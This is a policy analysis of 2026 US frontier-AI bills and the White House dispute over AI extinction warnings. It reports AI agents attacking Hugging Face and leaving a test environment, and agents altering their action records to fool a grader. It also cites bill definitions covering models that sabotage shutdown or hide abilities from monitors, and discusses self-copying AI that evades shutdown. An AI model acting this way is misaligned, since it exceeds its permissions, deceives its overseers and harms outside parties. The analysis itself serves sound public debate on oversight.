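- evades the control of its developer or user

The power extends to training and internal use, so the secretary could act before a company released anything. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached".

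The secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger left no time to give any. The order would last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to show it the evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so an equally short suspension under this bill could end before a judge considered it. Anthropic would still have received a written explanation, the conditions for lifting the order and a hearing under the bill, none of which the export-control letter guaranteed. In June, LawAI criticized the federal response as heavy-handed and based on improvised powers, with "no due process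 for the affected company", and wanted legislation to fix these problems.

This would be the only way any official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration could get around the limit by giving a different reason. If it used export controls again, the company would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's real motive.

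### What the states could still do

The July bill has no three-year limit on preemption. It closes three areas to the states permanently, unless Congress changes the law:

- what AI developers must disclose about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks, including state licences or approvals for models
- reports of AI safety incidents to governments

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets for preemption, but the bill's wording may not cover them. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A judge might well reject this argument, because the word "enforce" would have little effect if existing laws were exempt.

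States could keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules on how businesses and others use AI, protections for children, and rules on their own agencies' use of AI. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI probably relies on the first kind of law. A state law requiring a shutdown switch seems to fall outside all three areas closed to the states, although a company would surely challenge it in court.

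The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the clause protects every company that builds an AI model of any size. A state that decided smaller models had become dangerous could not require their developers to disclose catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would require nothing of them.

In return, state attorneys general could request the federal incident and audit reports, and could sue companies for up to $1 million per violation per day. Their case would have to wait if the US attorney general brought one over the same violations. These powers are part of what 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for in September. They don't include the power to set a higher standard, which Trahan's November revision would restore. The revision might regain the support of some safety advocates but lose that of Obernolte,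 who wanted a single national standard from the start.

### Lieu and Moran: a working off switch

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its AI system from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The company would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days. If the homeland security secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown.

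The incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than in the FRONTIER Act. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking the secretary would not pause the order.

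*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reproduces a press report that connects the bill with the Hugging Face attack. But the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors had at least a draft by then. The bill also fits the attack badly, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a test throughout. The government would answer that a test has to take place in a controlled environment, so the exercise stopped being a test when the agents got out.

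*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown, may occur before anyone is hurt. But the secretary could not act solely because a new model had become very good at designing pathogens, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary do so if the risk was imminent.

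### Sanders and Casar: a ban and a pause

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it in both chambers that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes a new federal agency that would enforce the ban and write the safety rules and review process that would end the pause.

The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence,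 to address the fear that other countries would keep developing it.

On the day of the announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have NIST, the government's standards agency, publish guidance on using AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore this guidance. The two proposals differ widely, though both treat AI agents as dangerous.

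### Drafts and narrower bills

John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's Senate draft may matter more than any of these, because Thune controls which bills reach the Senate floor until January. Their plan for federal oversight of catastrophic risks has a similar purpose to the FRONTIER Act, but its effect would depend largely on who set the standards and whether states could set stricter ones.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of another bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The outline has no legal wording, so it is at an earlier stage than the bills in the table.

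Other lawmakers would rely on lawsuits. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would both let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. This approach doesn't need a regulator who understands the models, but people can sue only after the damage is done, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report losses of control and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who also supports the superintelligence ban, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain safeguards are in place.

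### One model under each bill

Suppose a company has trained one model with 3×10^25 operations, spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years, and earned $800 million from the model last year.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require nothing of the company, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company could release it without showing it to the Energy Department.

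The FRONTIER Act would also require nothing at first, and it would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk. But computing used in later training counts towards the total, so if the company added slightly more than 7×10^25 operations to improve the model, it would cross the threshold and become a large frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report by the time it released the new version, and report serious incidents. Once the initial deadlines had passed, it would also need a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit. It would not need a licensed verifier, because it is too small for the top tier. Trahan's revision, by contrast, would let a state adopt stricter rules for the original model.

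The AI Kill Switch Act might already apply, since its $100 million threshold is based on the market price of the computing used to develop the system. If a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, training would take about 21 million chip-hours and cost about $52 million, well below the threshold. At $5 an hour, it would cost about $104 million, and the company would have to build a shutdown system and report incidents. The total could also exceed $100 million if the secretary counted failed runs and experiments as part of developing the model. The company meets the revenue test because its model was on sale last year. On a strict reading, a brand-new model would fail this test, however powerful it was, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

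Sanders and Casar's summary gives no computing threshold. Their proposal would require a company to stop developing a model classed as "advanced" until a new agency was ready, and to destroy one classed as superintelligent under supervision. How Thune and Klobuchar's bill would treat a model depends on their definition of a frontier developer. The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline would not bind companies unless it became law.

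### Defining superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence as an AI system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these features: it can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people in most domains, and it could change itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

Sanders and Casar's summary requires less: a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that models already on sale meet the first criterion. The second is hard to check because a direct test would be unsafe. Crowell & Moring gives different criteria for the introduced bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when a person tries to stop it. Testers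 could measure these more easily. But models had already broken into real companies by July 2026, so the ban could apply to existing products if meeting one criterion were enough.

The vague definition does little harm in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, where it only guides what the Energy Department studies. It is a much more serious problem in a ban that could send an engineer to prison for 20 years. Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress often writes broad standards and lets agencies fill in the details, and that the pause would give the new agency time to do so. This is a decent answer, but the agency's first officials would then decide most of what the ban prohibited.

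### Computing thresholds that age

A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to check, and a company knows before it starts training whether it will exceed it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing required halved each year, a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would need only 10^25 operations in a little over three years, and neither of the bills that use this threshold would cover it.

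The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting the under secretary raise the threshold but never lower it. The under secretary is supposed to account for better algorithms and set a threshold that includes every model presenting catastrophic risk, but has no power to include more models. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure smaller companies that the rules would not spread to them, though the revenue and spending tests already provide most of that protection.

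Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. Lieu and Moran's threshold would loosen by itself, because $100 million buys more computing every time prices fall. But they would have the homeland security secretary update the definitions every year, which makes theirs the easiest of the three to correct. Defenders of computing thresholds can say that the number is only a simple first filter, and that testers can then examine the models that matter. That works if someone can quickly raise or lower the number.

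### Whether a shutdown order would work

A company can usually turn off a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for all users within hours. But once a model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and an order to the developer would not delete those copies.

Lieu and Moran mostly avoid the problem by covering companies that offer AI as an online service. The FRONTIER Act goes further by also applying an emergency order to modified versions of the model and, in many cases, to new models trained on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly helped them break it. It would not reach an unrelated person running a copy in another country.

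Shutting down a model could also hurt people who depend on it, such as patients in a hospital that uses it. Lieu and Moran's bill would have the homeland security secretary consider slower steps, such as limiting the model's speed or moving users to a backup. Timing is a bigger weakness of the bill. OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, and under the bill a company would then have 15 days to tell the government. Officials could therefore learn of an emergency about three weeks late, when their power to respond would be of limited use. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would help, though it also starts only when the company has good reason to believe something happened.

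Shutdown powers would still have some use. Most of the leading American companies run their best models on computers they own or rent, so a shutdown order would work in many of the most likely cases. It would be least reliable against the kind of AI system people fear most, one that could copy itself to other computers before anyone gave the order.

### Testing without the power to block release

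Critics of compulsory testing can fairly question whether a company would care about a report without consequences. Hawley and Blumenthal's tests would be classified, so customers and journalists might never learn that a model had done badly.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a proposed framework with compulsory testing by CAISI. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and companies could launch if it missed a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. The institute also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five frontier laboratories. This is a reason to prefer Hawley and Blumenthal's public testers to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers, provided that Congress funds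 the public testers.

There is still a good case for a bill that requires only testing. Federal officials would learn what the most capable models can do before the public could use them, which they could not count on under a voluntary scheme. Congress would get evidence for stricter rules, and a company that ignored a federal warning might find it hard to defend itself in court if the test report became public. A testing bill is also easier to pass than a licensing bill. But these benefits would take time, and the first model to fail badly might be on sale before they arrive.

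Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model in the most serious cases. The FRONTIER Act includes such a procedure, but only for imminent danger. If a verifier finds a company's precautions inadequate but the danger is not yet imminent, the bill does not clearly require the company to make the recommended fixes before release.

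### The coalition's minimum demands

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate about what any AI law must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which focus on extreme risks, to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. They made three demands:

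- The government, not the companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and companies must not be able to opt out.
- Federal law must set a strong minimum and let states go further.

They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", but did not ask for a ban, a pause or a licence. Their list was the least they could accept, and a longer one would probably have lost them some of the signatures.

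The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting the first two demands. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Companies would have to use outside auditors, but only the largest would need an independent judgement on whether their precautions were adequate. The bill does not meet the third demand. Hawley and Blumenthal would leave state law in place and require independent testing, but they postpone the safety standards to a later law. Lieu and Moran would also leave state safety laws in place and have the government set a shutdown requirement, but they do not provide for general evaluation of models. Trahan's revision comes closest to meeting all three, but in November it still had no Republican author.

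## The White House case against extinction warnings, and the replies

### 8 to 16 September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

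Coxon expected people to suspect a publicity exercise and denied that it was one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes him as writing that executives often soften their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he objected to the race itself because he thought a company under enough pressure would have to cut corners.

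Some of his colleagues agreed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". On 11 September Joe Benton, who had also worked on alignment there, said he had resigned two weeks earlier. He warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, the Los Angeles Times reported.

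Reporters asked Trump about the warnings that week. "It's going to be fine," he told one, adding that there would always be "a little gear" to stop the machines. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing to China. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the American lead at about a year.

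On Saturday 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

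Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

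The next day, in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday 14 September he posted repeatedly on Truth Social. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. That afternoon he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation or his two impeachments, and called himself "the Hoax Buster".

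Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took a call from Trump the same day while on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He told reporters that they should slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would lose its edge over China. He also said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House.

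David Sacks made a fuller case to CBS News around the same time. News reports often call him Trump's AI adviser, but he had already left that post, in May according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and in March according to other accounts. He was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president but can't make policy. Sacks called the reaction a "panic" and said politicians had an incentive to amplify fear before an election. By 16 September he was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

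### Whether the danger is overblown

Sacks acknowledged that AI has risks, but told CBS News that "these risks can be managed" and that he wanted to "proceed safely". A good argument for this view is that engineers usually make a dangerous technology safer by using it, finding the faults and fixing them. Anthropic did this in June, when it trained a filter to block the jailbreak that Amazon had found. After the July break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their tests and added monitoring. Amodei himself says that no one was hurt in the Hugging Face attack.

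Johnson also argued from experience. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying, "We've all seen this movie before." He said that the media and social media get worked up, and everyone hears that they will be dead in ten years. He explained that Trump was saying "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". The argument is that people have predicted the end of the world many times, so a listener should start out sceptical of the next prediction.

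But Hubinger could agree with that sentence, since someone who puts the risk at a little over 10% still thinks people will probably survive the decade. Johnson was denying that extinction is certain, while the researchers had said only that it is too likely to ignore. The argument from experience is also limited because people can only look back on disasters they survived.

Trial and error also works only if people can correct the errors. Coxon told CBS News that nobody could simply unplug a superintelligent system, because "it could be copying itself over to other computers". If so, Trump's "little gear" would fail in the case that worries people. Sacks may be right that engineers will find a solution in time, but he wrote to the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Hubinger, who can see what happens in the lab, says there is no plan yet.

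Even a small chance of extinction would matter a great deal. A sceptic who thinks Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high would still put the risk at 1%, which, with about eight billion people alive, means 80 million expected deaths. But nobody knows how to tell a 1% risk from a 0.001% risk, and anyone can justify almost any policy by multiplying a made-up probability by eight billion. The argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence behind the estimates.

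### The evidence for extinction

Government testers have measured AI's ability to hack, and the evidence for it is strong. People have also tried to misuse AI. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, Anthropic disclosed that people had tried to get around its controls to build biological weapons, and it linked one attempt to a military research complex. It also said that Iran had tried to use its models to target US Navy ships, the Los Angeles Times reported. These cases justify rules on testing and security, but in all of them a person chose the target.

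To cause human extinction, AI would have to become far more capable than people, have aims its developers did not intend, keep pursuing them when people tried to stop it, and find a way to kill everyone. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

Amodei says AI companies have already begun to use AI to improve AI. Anthropic reported on 17 September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and people still supervise the work. It is reasonable to forecast rapid progress from this evidence, though it is hard to say how far it will go.

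The evidence about unintended aims is better. OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack and tried to trick the automated grader by altering the record of their actions. Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* quotes a September op-ed by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist: "Nobody knows how to reliably instill a designer's priorities into a new model."

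Whether AI would resist correction is less clear. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and developers could miss a serious problem until after launch. But a model's ability to recognise a test doesn't show that it is hiding anything.

Nobody has shown the last step, that an AI system could kill everyone. The most specific forecast in the part of Amodei's essay about the Hugging Face attack is the botnet, which would be an economic disaster that people could recover from. He says the damage would grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards, but he doesn't describe how it would lead to extinction.

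Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC that week that a one-in-ten risk of extinction within ten years was "not unreasonable", Constantin reports. Estimates like his and Hubinger's are informed judgements rather than measurements, because there are no past cases to count. They deserve some weight because the people making them understand the technology well. But people who think AI will be enormously powerful are probably more likely to join a company like Anthropic, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

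This evidence shows that developers can't reliably control the agents they have now, and that the problem could become much more dangerous as the agents improve. It doesn't establish a 10% chance of extinction, or any other number. But "hoax" is the wrong word for the warnings, because a hoax is a deliberate deception and there is no good evidence that Coxon, Hubinger and the others don't believe what they say.

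### China

Many Republicans find the argument about China the most persuasive. Sacks told CBS News that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead", adding, "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop." On this view, a pause would only mean that an authoritarian government built dangerous AI first, and the United States would face the same technology with less power to influence it.

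China's early reaction gave him some support. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump went further and claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had declared that his country would not hold AI back. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump's post gave no source for this. A hostile newspaper article is also only weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in a negotiation.

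Amodei replies that he isn't proposing a pause. In the September essay, he says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So Sacks and Johnson were mostly attacking Bernie Sanders's position rather than Amodei's.

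They could still object to Amodei's version. He hopes that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. Trump thinks the American lead is about a year. If both are right and only American companies slow down, the delay would use up the entire lead.

There are two ways around this besides an agreement with China. First, the United States could extend its lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 if policymakers tighten controls on the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories need and disrupt their efforts to copy the abilities of American models, known as distillation. Second, Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress, because if Chinese companies learn from the best American models, they would have less to copy when those models improved more slowly. Neither point guarantees that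 the lead would survive, and Anthropic has an interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

The argument about China also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the researchers are right about loss of control, a country that builds it first without solving alignment would gain very little. A person's view of the race with China therefore depends a great deal on their view of the danger.

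Sacks and Johnson have a strong case against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against testing, audits or incident reports, which take little time away from development. Amodei's plan is somewhere in between, since it is risky if China keeps going at full speed but safer the longer the American lead is.

### Whether existing law is enough

Trump claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He added that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, probably a reference to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. The suspension is the best evidence for his claim about existing power, because officials got the model off the market within hours without a new law.

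But they had to improvise with export controls, and they acted only after Amazon's chief executive went to the Treasury secretary. Counting on such a warning every time would be unwise. The government had no warning of the July attack, because no federal law required OpenAI to report what its agents were doing in tests.

Criminal law has a different gap, because hacking statutes usually apply only when a person broke in on purpose. OpenAI told its agents to solve a test and did not tell them to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent.

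Sacks relies mainly on product liability, the law that lets people sue a company over a dangerous product. In a post on X, reproduced in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he told the companies to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". His argument has merit because a company knows its own model better than any regulator could, and having to pay for the harm the model causes gives it a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent that harm. Liability also doesn't require anyone to write rules in advance for a technology that changes every few months.

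Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for very large ones, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company with $200 billion in assets releases a model that causes $600 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and its victims recover at most a third of their losses. Before the release, the company also had no financial reason to prefer a $200 billion disaster to a $600 billion one. Amodei's botnet would be a disaster on roughly this scale. Mandatory insurance could close some of the gap, but it would require a new law, and insurers would want someone to test the models.

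Existing law is therefore a reasonable answer to many everyday harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. But for catastrophic risks, it gives the government only a few improvised ways to react and almost no way to find out about a danger early.

### Slowing down without permission

Sacks had a simpler answer for companies that were frightened of their own models, telling CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He wrote on X that he supported the companies' decision to be responsible if the unreleased models were scary enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

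He is right that no American law requires a company to train a more powerful model. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman had told his staff that week that he was willing to slow OpenAI's work on frontier systems even if nobody else did. The companies' commitments on outside evaluators also required no legislation. It is therefore fair to ask why a chief executive who thinks he might be endangering humanity would wait for a government to stop him.

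The usual reply is that one company slowing down by itself doesn't remove the danger. Two companies might both prefer to go slowly together, but fear being overtaken more than anything else. Each will race to keep up if it expects the other to race, and may race even if it expects the other to slow down, because it could win. Both then move faster than either wants. Coxon thought this had already happened at Anthropic, whose staff, he wrote, "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

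An agreement among competitors to slow down would solve the problem, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Companies may well need permission for such an agreement, although each can slow down on its own without it. This is what Amodei means when he says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

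An agreement would also be hard to enforce. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. If nobody can measure how fast a company is advancing, its rivals can't tell whether it has broken a promise to slow down. Evaluators inside the companies might help because they could watch training as it happened.

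Sacks's arguments also conflict somewhat with each other. If OpenAI and Anthropic took his advice and stopped, the United States would lose much of its lead over China, which he says would be a disaster. He might answer that other American companies would take over, since he told CBS News that developers who can't make AI safe "should step aside for people who can". But those companies would have the same unsolved problem and might worry less about it.

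Still, "If you can't control it, then don't do it" is a stricter rule than most of the bills in Congress contain, and Sanders could say the same thing. The disagreement is over who decides whether a company can control its model. Sacks and Johnson would leave that to the company. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in a statement that "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself" and called for strict rules, Truthout reported. Sacks doesn't seem to trust Amodei either, so he should find it difficult to dismiss her point.

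### Whether rules would create a cartel

Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", a group of competitors that limit production to protect their profits. Economists use a related term, regulatory capture, for rules that end up serving the industry they were meant to control. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October opinion piece in The American Conservative, makes the argument most fully. It claims that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with onerous rules, so new competitors would fail early. Rules could also burden open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

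Sacks also attacks the evaluators. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the American Conservative points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has since hired another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. The complaint is reasonable, because even an honest evaluator may find it awkward to publish bad news about a company it has personal or financial links to. The basic facts of the July attack don't depend on METR alone, though, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and OpenAI admitted that its agents were probably responsible.

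A leak in October gave critics more evidence to cite. It showed that Anthropic had been sharing a draft bill with members of Congress. In *AI #191*, the blogger thezvi called the bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged it stronger in some ways, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. It also seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. A company that wanted to be regulated only on convenient terms might well write such a bill.

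Amodei defended the company by listing decisions that had lost it money or influence. It had delayed the release of Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and fought the Defense Department over how the military could use its models. His critic Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed other decisions, including deals for $500 billion in computing power and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promises to stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Both lists seem accurate, and together they suggest that the company sometimes gives up profit for safety but is still racing to develop AI.

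The cost of complying depends on how Congress writes the law. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on the very largest developers, so they seem unlikely to put a start-up out of business. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would be much worse for small companies if it also bound those trying to catch up. Sacks has a good argument against letting Anthropic write the rules or choose the inspectors, but using government testers would address most of it, and he has not shown that all safety rules would create a cartel.

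Trump's argument conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks the rules would make those leaders richer. Both could be right only if they were talking about different rules.

### Motives and money

Much of the White House case concerns the motives of people who give warnings, which have no bearing on whether the warnings are true. A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it to attract investors, and a sincere researcher can be wrong. Motives are still worth checking, because most people can't examine an unreleased model and have to decide whom to trust.

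The companies that gave the warnings had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share sale, and OpenAI was preparing one. Sceptics have long pointed out that predictions that a product will be powerful enough to end the world may impress investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A leader benefits from a slowdown more than a company trying to catch up. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster, so his support is harder to explain this way.

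Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. His article shows that someone can distrust Amodei completely and still want regulation, since the case for public rules is, if anything, stronger when the companies are untrustworthy.

The sceptics also had money at stake. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He had also tied part of his political reputation to an AI boom. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in companies including SpaceX and Facebook. Their interests don't all favour one side, since Musk, who runs SpaceX, had endorsed Amodei. But any argument for discounting Amodei's warning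 because he owns shares also applies to Trump's reassurance.

The claim that greed motivates the warnings is hard to apply to Coxon. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six to keep their stock, so he left with none. A higher share price for Anthropic wouldn't have made him richer, though he could have other motives, such as fame or a future career in politics.

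The claim about the election has a plausible version and a much less plausible one. Sacks gave the plausible version when he told CBS News that politicians had an incentive to amplify fear. Voters disliked data centers, and many Republican lawmakers worried that AI would push people towards the Democrats. At least one candidate probably took advantage of this. Jasmine Sun, a writer on the ChinaTalk programme, thought that public anger about data centers had combined with the safety warnings over the summer, which helps to explain why Coxon's posts spread so far.

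The less plausible version is that someone planned the panic. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Basu reports that Sacks has also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Safety groups have wealthy donors, and some of them probably coordinate their publicity, as most campaigns do. But Altman and Amodei had warned the Senate about AI in 2023, long before this election, and the July attack was an accident. Sacks would need evidence that someone had arranged Coxon's resignation, and in public he mostly pointed to the timing.

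### Republicans who rejected the word "hoax"

Some conservatives took the warnings seriously, though they disagreed with one another about what to do.

Thom Tillis openly objected to Trump's use of the word, but he prefers industry-led rules, which are very different from the federal standards and independent testing that Maria Cantwell wants. He has also called the public's hostility to data centers irrational. His position is close to Johnson's, except that Tillis wants companies to face some consequence when they break the rules.

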